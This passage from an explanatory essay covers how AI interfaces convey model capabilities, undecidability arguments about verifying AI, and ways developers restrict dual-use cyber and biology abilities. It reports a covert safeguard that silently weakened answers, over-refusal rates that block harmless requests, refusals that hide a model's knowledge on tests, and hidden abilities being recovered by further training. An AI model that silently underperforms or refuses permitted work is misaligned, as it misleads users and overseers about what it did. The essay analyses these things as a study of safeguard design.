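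Small errors also add up over seven choices. If users recognise the right branch 90% of the time and never go back, 48% will reach their task (0.9^7). If they recognise it 99% of the time, 93% will.

The archivist's success would depend on how the menu grouped the tasks. The task of reading her register could be listed under pictures, languages or history, and she might not think to look under any of these. She would probably recognise "turn paper records into a spreadsheet" because it describes her goal. She could find the capability through that label even though she believes that no chatbot can read the handwriting.

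Unpredictable performance also makes a model's capabilities hard to label. Furnas points out that short labels are possible only when the sets they describe aren't random. If the items are completely unrelated, no label is useful, and a designer can do little better than list them. If a model handles most pictures but fails at a scattered few, the label "work with pictures" will mislead some of the people who choose it.

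However, the last screen can correct the label. Once the archivist has reached her task, the interface only has to show her whether the model can do it. Users can look up a single entry instead of reading the 50,000-word book.

A text box is faster than any menu because one request can reach any task in a single step, but it lacks labels. Furnas suggested combining the two methods by searching to reach the right neighbourhood and then browsing from there. A model can now build something like this for each request. In *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025), a system that generated an interactive interface for every query had clear advantages over conversation, particularly for structured tasks with a lot of information. Refining each interface could take several minutes, which would be far too slow for seven menus in a row. However, a list of eight phrases should take much less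 time to generate than a working interface.

### Missing entries and outdated ones

A lookup works only if someone has filled in the entries, and designers don't know everything a model can do, so even an unlimited screen wouldn't solve the problem. Lu and colleagues spent about ten cents on each new task. At that rate, a million tasks would cost about $100,000, which a large developer could easily afford, so money isn't necessarily the main obstacle. But the tasks would still be limited to those a particular model had generated, and the scoring method was least reliable on the hardest ones. It is also much easier to show by testing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one, so many of the entries marked "no" would be doubtful.

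The entries also go out of date. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) describes an ideal user's knowledge of an AI as a function that marks each input as one to trust or not to trust. People learn a rough version of this function over many interactions, and an update can make it wrong. Suppose an update to the invented model fixes 30,000 of its 50,000 failures but breaks 10,000 tasks that used to work. The success rate rises from 95% to 97%, yet someone who knew exactly which tasks the old model could do would now be wrong about 40,000 of them. The 10,000 new failures would do the most harm, because this user has good reason to trust the model with those tasks.

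These problems need different remedies. Better menus and descriptions can make up for the small screen, but designers can learn more about what the system can do only by testing it or learning from users. Bansal and colleagues want developers to keep new versions compatible with what users have learned to expect. A developer might therefore reject an update that raises the average score if it breaks too many tasks that people rely on.

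### The appeal to undecidability

Some authors argue from Rice's theorem, published in 1953, that designers' ignorance has a deeper cause. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (Brossard, 2026) states the theorem as follows: no non-trivial semantic property of programs is decidable. A semantic property concerns what a program does, such as translating French, rather than how its code is written. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. It is decidable if a single procedure can correctly answer, for every possible program, whether the program has it.

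The usual proof relies on Alan Turing's discovery that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a checker could determine whether any given program translates French. For any program *M*, someone could write a new program that runs *M*, ignores the result, and then translates French. The new program translates French exactly when *M* stops, so the checker could be used to determine whether any program stops, which Turing proved is impossible.

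In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) uses the theorem to argue that no computable procedure can correctly certify which agents are generally intelligent. If the argument works for general intelligence, it should also work for specific capabilities such as reading old handwriting, so a designer could never complete the list of what a model can do.

*Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey, recommends Rice's theorem as a tool for proving limits on AI "within its assumptions." The theorem assumes that a procedure for deciding whether a program has some behaviour must work for every program. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) cautions that this doesn't rule out deciding particular cases. For example, no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it adds correctly. People can still trust a calculator because its engineers built it from parts whose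 behaviour they understood.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues make a similar point about safety in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024). No general test can determine whether an arbitrary AI meets a given standard, but developers could build systems from components proved to meet it. Developers of general-purpose models don't work this way, but the reason is their training methods rather than Rice's theorem.

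Rice's theorem also covers programs that can accept inputs of any length and run forever, whereas a neural network with a fixed input size always finishes after a fixed amount of computation. Melo and colleagues observe that if the network's input is *L* bits long, someone could in principle check all 2^*L* inputs. Majumdar's argument has a related weakness, because his definition limits each agent's computing power, memory and time, and the theorem doesn't automatically apply to agents with such limits. If the set of tasks were finite too, a tester could in principle run an agent on all of them.

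In practice, nobody could check every input. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, or pieces of text. The number of possible 20-token prompts is

50,000^20 ≈ 10^94

A machine that checked a billion 20-token prompts every second would need about 10^85 seconds to check them all, and the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. Most of the prompts would be gibberish, but there would still be far too many sensible ones to check, and many real prompts are much longer than 20 tokens.

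The obstacle is therefore the number of cases, and one option for designers is to test a sample. If a developer picked 1,000 of the million hypothetical tasks at random, the measured failure rate would usually fall within about 1.4 percentage points of the true 5%. The sample wouldn't identify most of the failures, and the developer would need a reasonable list of tasks to draw from. But the developer could then tell users that the system "succeeds at about 95% of tasks," which may be all that many of them need.

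Agents complicate the argument, because a model that always finishes its answer may still run forever when software calls it in a loop. Melo and colleagues propose restoring the guarantee by limiting the number of steps. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that such limits only make it possible to check one fixed system at a time. He argues that no single procedure can check all finite systems, or always tell in advance whether a safe system will stay safe after it rewrites itself.

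Even if Gumbau Mezquita is right, an interface has to describe only one product at a time. When developers update the model, they can test the new version rather than predict its capabilities from the old one. He is also concerned with proofs of safety, where even one exception may be unacceptable. The archivist needs much weaker assurance before she uploads a page.

### What one user would value

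Majumdar also argues, without relying on Rice's theorem, that an AI's competence is always relative to some mix of tasks. If a tester has no idea which tasks will come up, the only average score they can guarantee is the model's score on its worst task. A company that designs one opening screen for everybody is in a similar position, although it at least knows which requests are common. Its job would be easier if it only had to tell the archivist what would be useful to her.

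Suppose 30 of the million types of task come up in her work. An interface could use 30 ticks and crosses to show her which of them the model can do. Identifying those 30 is harder. It could take up to 600 bits of information, most of which has to come from her. At the estimated one bit per letter, that is about a paragraph of text. She could write a short description of her job, or let the system look through her files if she is comfortable with that.

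This aim is much more realistic than describing everything, but a list based on her present work would leave out abilities that could change it. She may never have considered putting the whole collection online because it would have taken years of typing. A good list would include a few tasks she doesn't do yet, and the designer would have to guess which ones she might want.

### The precedent of the computer

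A general-purpose computer also has an open-ended set of functions, because it can run any program that fits in its memory, and nobody expects the screen to display them all. People install applications, such as a spreadsheet or a photo editor, and each one names a small part of what the machine can do and provides controls for it.

General-purpose models could become usable in the same way. Subramonyam and colleagues recommend dedicated tools for specific tasks, such as writing a screenplay or programming in Java. These tools could detect missing details in a request and prompt the user for them ("who is your audience?"). *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) sets a stricter standard for functions that AI agents will use. Each should be self-contained, have clearly structured inputs and outputs, and behave consistently enough for an agent to rely on it when planning.

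Packaging also makes designers' ignorance less of a problem. A computer manufacturer doesn't need to understand accounting, because a software company that understands it can write the accounting program. Similarly, a company that serves archives could test a model on hundreds of old registers and sell a transcription tool only if the results were good enough.

The comparison fails in two ways. First, an ordinary program usually does the same thing each time, while a tool built on a model inherits the model's uneven performance and may stop working properly after an update. Second, a model may have abilities that nobody has built into a tool. If no one has written a program to read old handwriting, a computer owner loses little by not knowing that the machine could run one. But a model might already be able to read the register, so the archivist could be missing help that is available today.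 On the other hand, she could upload a page and ask, without waiting for a software company.

### The version that stands

A finite interface can communicate an open-ended set of capabilities, because a short description can cover an unlimited number of them, and a menu or text box can lead to any one of them. But it can't show people in advance exactly where a model will succeed if the model's failures follow no simple pattern, its developers haven't found them all, and each update changes them.

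How much an interface can communicate therefore depends partly on the model behind it. Making a model's failures more regular would make the model easier to describe, even if the interface stayed the same. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* suggests that people may work better with a simpler, more consistent AI than with a more capable one that is harder to understand. The simpler AI would make sense for someone asking about a sudden headache, who may not recognise a bad answer. The nurse would probably prefer the more capable model, since she can throw away a bad toast and ask for another.

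## Making useful abilities visible while restricting hazardous ones

Menus, example galleries, suggested tasks and automated exploration can lead people to a model's dangerous abilities as well as its useful ones. If a developer used Lu and colleagues' method to have one model invent thousands of tasks for another, the resulting archive might include successes the developer wouldn't want to publish.

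Dangerous abilities are hard to leave out because they are often the same as the useful ones. Suppose a security engineer at the nurse's hospital finds a flaw in the software that stores patient records. She asks a model to write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in, so she can tell whether to take the system offline tonight. A criminal who wants to hold the records to ransom could send the same request. An ability that serves both defence and attack is called dual use. When Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it gave this overlap as a reason for restricting broad areas of cybersecurity and biology.

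The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Information Hazards* (2011), defined an information hazard as a risk that the spread of true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The hazard may lie in detailed data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, or in a general idea. Bostrom argued that drawing attention to something already known can also be hazardous, because people who want to do harm have a huge number of possible methods to search through, and publicity about the most effective ones shortens the search. Would-be attackers therefore have a discoverability problem, as ordinary users do, and their difficulty helps protect everyone else.

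### Four ways to restrict an ability

| Approach | What the developer does | Who can still use the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding | Doesn't mention that the ability exists | Anyone who finds it |
| Refusing | Trains the model to decline, or blocks requests with separate software | Nobody, unless the safeguard fails |
| Tiered access | Gives different users different parts of the model's abilities, according to who they are or what they have agreed to | Approved users |
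| Removing | Keeps the model from learning the ability, or trains it away | Nobody, unless someone puts it back |

Developers usually combine several of these measures. Refusals protect against the criminal but also stop the hospital engineer, so developers have added tiered access for people like her.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos is for approved security specialists and life scientists. Fable can look for flaws in software, but its safeguards redirect requests to write exploits, or to find flaws in a program from its compiled form alone, to Claude Opus, an older and less capable model. Anthropic may treat source code and compiled programs differently because defenders are more likely than attackers to have the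 source code. The distinction is rough, since attackers can also read the code of open-source software.

The restrictions can also affect ordinary work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding by agents, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Anthropic says the safeguards probably lowered Fable's results, because Opus completed the security tasks that the safeguards stopped. Chance may account for some of the five-point difference.

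OpenAI has made a similar division within one model. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking became OpenAI's first general-purpose model with protections for "High" cybersecurity capability (*GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, 2026). By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached the next level, "Critical." According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model meets that threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and write working exploits for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

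OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how much a user's level of access affects what the model will do. With standard access, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that someone could use a security flaw. With Daybreak Blue, a form of access for approved defenders, it completed 92%. For authorised practice attacks, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. But in a separate test of arbitrary cyber requests, Astra fully completed only 3.5%, even with Daybreak Blue.

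With tiered access, developers judge the person rather than the request, and that judgement can also be wrong. OpenAI's list of threats includes stolen accounts and approved users who exceed their permissions. Developers can also exclude people with a real need. According to Fortune (2026), the first testers with full access to Astra's security abilities included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations. Mythos 5.1 was initially available only to certain US organisations, although hospitals elsewhere may face the same criminals as US hospitals.

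Companies also have commercial reasons to widen access. Fortune reports that OpenAI considers defensive security a critical source of revenue. In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI argues for wider access on public-interest grounds, saying that trusted people across society should be able to use these tools to protect themselves. Either motive could lead it to approve more customers, so such a decision doesn't show which mattered more.

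### What developers announce and what they withhold

Both companies disclose that their models have dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated on the day of Astra's release that the model could find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them "without a person guiding each step." System cards, the longer documents in which developers report safety tests, give more evidence.

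In one of these tests, Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours. Experts then found that the tested version lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt its exploit, which took another 12 hours. OpenAI told the software's maintainers about the flaws but withheld the browser's name, its detailed settings and how the exploit worked, because some systems might still be vulnerable. It shared its detailed scenarios for biological attacks with selected outside reviewers but not with the public.

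In Bostrom's terms, OpenAI published the idea and withheld the data. Defenders learn from the announcement that well-protected software may be less safe than before and that repairs are more urgent. Attackers learn this too, but not which browser to attack or how.

These disclosures can still mislead readers about the product they use. Astra earned its perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws, with Daybreak Blue access. An ordinary subscriber who read about the score would overestimate what her version can do.

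Refusals can lower a model's test score and hide what it knows. On 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.3%. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%, a difference of 16 questions. The model would probably have got some of those wrong, so its knowledge lies between the two figures. A regulator who saw only the lower score might think the model less dangerous than it is.

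### Keeping an ability out of the model

A company's filters and account checks don't help once others have their own copy of the model. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers inside the network, so anyone can run the model on their own computers and train it further. Greenblatt and colleagues often recovered a hidden programming ability by training on a single example, so an ability that a model only hides may not stay hidden for long.

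Training-data filtering aims to prevent the model from learning the ability. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed text about dual-use biology from the training data. The resulting models did poorly on questions used as a stand-in for knowledge of biological threats, while their general abilities were unaffected. They also resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens, roughly the length of 2,000 books. They were much more resistant than the password-locked models because they had little hidden knowledge to recover.

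But a web search or a pasted article can give a filtered model the information its training left out, much as the French-English dictionary did in the earlier example. And some abilities may not depend on particular texts. In 2026, Anthropic tested models on predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a step in designing gene therapies that could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic hadn't explicitly trained its Mythos-class models for this, but they outperformed specialised protein models by reasoning from their knowledge of biology. The test didn't involve filtering, and these models had presumably read a great deal of biology, but the result suggests that a developer might have to remove far more than the obviously dangerous texts.

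Filtering training data would be even harder for cybersecurity. A model has to learn what is wrong with programs to repair them, so it is hard to see which texts a developer could remove without making the model worse at programming.

Filtering training data also removes the ability for everyone, so a company that wanted to give a vaccine researcher access would need a second, unfiltered model. Perhaps for this reason, OpenAI mainly describes refusals, monitoring and limits on access as the safeguards for Astra's biology and security abilities. Its 2026 system cards do mention filtering training data for other purposes, such as reducing personal information and sexual content involving minors.

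### The case for secrecy

Many people who might misuse a model won't work hard at it. A bored teenager who doesn't know that a chatbot could help him break into his school's network may never ask. Hiding an ability takes the developer almost no effort and doesn't require a classifier (software that sorts requests into allowed and suspicious ones).

Small obstacles can matter even against more serious attackers. OpenAI expects that someone trying to make a biological weapon would need repeated help with many steps, so it worries less about a single harmful answer and tries to slow people down with refusals, blocks and bans. Anthropic doubts it can prevent every way of defeating its safeguards, but aims to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough to detect before people use them widely. It also charges for some blocked requests to discourage coordinated attacks.

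But these obstacles come from safeguards, which would work just as well if everyone knew about the ability. Secrecy alone mainly hinders people who make little effort. Someone who tries 300 times will probably find an ability that a model shows in only 1% of attempts. The archivist might never have tried, whereas a criminal who expects a large ransom has good reason to keep going.

Secrecy also keeps the information from people who could use it well. A hospital has to decide how quickly to repair its software, a regulator what to require of developers, and voters may want a say in both. If other companies are likely to develop the same ability, hiding it gains only a little time, and defenders who don't know about the threat can't use that time to prepare. For an ability as serious as Astra's, the argument for announcing it seems much stronger than the argument for silence. There is also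 a strong argument for withholding working exploits, which a developer can do while still announcing the ability.

### A safeguard that users couldn't see

A developer can also hide the restriction, as Anthropic tried to do with Fable 5. Anthropic disclosed in the system card, quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), that it would limit the model's effectiveness on requests related to developing advanced language models, without telling the user. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports critics' objection that a tool should either do what people ask or tell them it won't. About a day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible.

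In a statement that Willison (2026) quotes in a second post, Anthropic said it hid the safeguard because people can probe one they can see, so a visible safeguard has to be robust, which takes time. It said a hidden one could be aimed more narrowly and would catch very few harmless requests. Anthropic told Goldman that users might see more false alarms as it refined its classifiers, so openness can inconvenience ordinary users.

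Hiding the restriction also makes failures harder to interpret. A researcher who got a weak answer from Fable 5 could reasonably have concluded that the model was bad at the task, or that her own idea was bad. The restriction would have affected only three requests in 10,000, but a user who knew about the policy couldn't tell which ones, so she might suspect the safeguard whenever an answer on a related subject disappointed her.

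### Kerckhoffs's principle

Security engineers have a long-standing rule against relying on this kind of secrecy. In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Only the key has to be secret, and the army can change the key if the enemy learns it.

The principle applies quite well to tiered access. Anthropic can publicly describe what Mythos 5.1 does, because knowing this doesn't give anyone an approved account. If a criminal steals an account, the company can close it, much as an army would change a stolen key.

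It applies less neatly to refusals, which have no key. A model learns from examples which requests to refuse, and nobody can prove that it will refuse every dangerous one, so information about the safeguard can help someone find its weak points. OpenAI gave its testers access to its internal safeguard policies and to Astra's private reasoning, and reports that this made weaknesses easier to find, which is a good reason not to publish either.

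But OpenAI's testing also follows Kerckhoffs's advice, because it examines how well the safeguards hold up against people who know more about them than outsiders should. For models, the principle works better as a rule for testing than for publication. A developer can keep a safeguard's details secret as an extra precaution, provided it would still be willing to release the model if those details leaked. Anthropic's explanation of the hidden safeguard suggests that the company relied on secrecy partly because a robust version wasn't ready.

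### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal occurs when a system declines a harmless request. Anthropic made Fable 5's safeguards cautious so that it could release the model sooner. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, a figure that includes both justified and mistaken interventions. By September, Anthropic reported that its biology safeguards stopped 85% fewer harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine than at launch, and that users of its coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interventions by the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of the second reduction came from a policy change that allows people to use Fable 5.1 to look for software flaws, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the safeguards got much better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

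OpenAI's biology tests of Astra show the trade-off more clearly. Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the most dangerous requests, up from 94.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also wrongly refused 2.2% of harmless requests, up from 1.1%. These tests measured the model without its separate monitoring software.

Suppose people send 100,000 biology requests, of which 100 are severely dangerous and the rest harmless. At these rates, Sol would handle about 94 of the dangerous requests safely and refuse about 1,100 harmless ones. Astra would handle nearly all 100 safely but refuse about 2,200 harmless ones, which would make up more than 95% of its refusals. Stopping six more dangerous requests would thus mean refusing about 1,100 more harmless ones. That could still be worthwhile if one of the six might have contributed to an epidemic. The real numbers will differ because OpenAI's test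 prompts aren't a sample of ordinary traffic.

An outside test by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found the same pattern. With its safeguards, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from Sol's 66.2%, but the share of harmless requests it answered fell from 99% to 95.3%. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests across subjects generally. These findings can both be true because biology is a small part of what people ask about.

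These figures count refusals but don't measure what people conclude from them. The closest evidence comes from older systems, such as the database interface PLANES, whose users saw it reject some of their questions and wrongly assumed that it would reject many others. The archivist could make a similar mistake if she uploaded a nineteenth-century pharmacist's ledger listing doses of arsenic and mercury, and a safeguard wrongly flagged it as a request about poisons. If the product replied only that it couldn't help, she might conclude that it couldn't read old handwriting after all.

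Agents create more opportunities for this mistake. OpenAI warns that Astra's safety checks may stop legitimate work that doesn't seem related to cybersecurity, including long-running agent tasks. An employee whose agent stops halfway through a job may conclude that it can't do long jobs.

### What a refusal should tell the user

The archivist needs to know that a rule stopped her request, so that she doesn't mistake the refusal for a lack of ability. But the message shouldn't say that the model could have done the task, because models also refuse tasks they would have failed. "This product doesn't help with writing exploits" is accurate whether or not the model is able to write them. "I can't write exploits" is ambiguous, and its most natural reading, that the model lacks the ability, is false if the model is Astra.

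Anthropic's current design meets much of this need. According to Anthropic's help article *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, users see a notice when a safeguard redirects their request, and a label shows which model answered. The article lists the restricted areas, explains how to report a mistake, and directs security specialists to a verification programme. It also explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results. If the notice identified the ledger as the cause and toxicology as the subject, the archivist would know that the handwriting wasn't the problem.

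If the notice identified the exact line that caused the refusal, the archivist could remove it and continue, but an attacker could use the same information to find the safeguard's limits. Naming only the general subject reveals much less, since Anthropic already publishes the list of subjects. A company could reserve fuller explanations for people it has verified.

The hardest case is a user whom OpenAI suspects. The company makes Astra's refusals stricter for accounts it considers higher risk. Telling these users about the stricter refusals would warn the attackers among them, but saying nothing would leave a wrongly suspected researcher thinking Astra is less useful than her colleagues say. One compromise is to give everyone the same notice about the restricted subject, with a link to apply for trusted access. OpenAI already prompts some flagged users to apply.

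### Whether suggestions should skip restricted subjects

Sample prompts and unrequested offers show abilities to people who weren't looking for them. This is their main advantage for the archivist, but it is a reason not to use them for hazardous abilities. A suggestion to write an exploit would draw attention to the idea, and most people who tried it would get a refusal and learn nothing useful about the product.

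Leaving biology out of Fable 5.1's suggestions altogether would go too far. Anthropic's safeguards still redirect many requests about research biology, but the model can answer ordinary medical questions. Without any biology suggestions, someone with a question about a vaccine might think the product couldn't discuss it. This would add to the effect of over-refusal, because people would see no example of the permitted task and no reason to try it.

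Designers could instead base suggestions on each user's permissions and run every suggestion through the product's safeguards before displaying it. The hospital engineer might then see an offer to check her own code for flaws, which Fable 5.1 allows. An offer to test whether a flaw is exploitable would appear only after the company approved her for that work.
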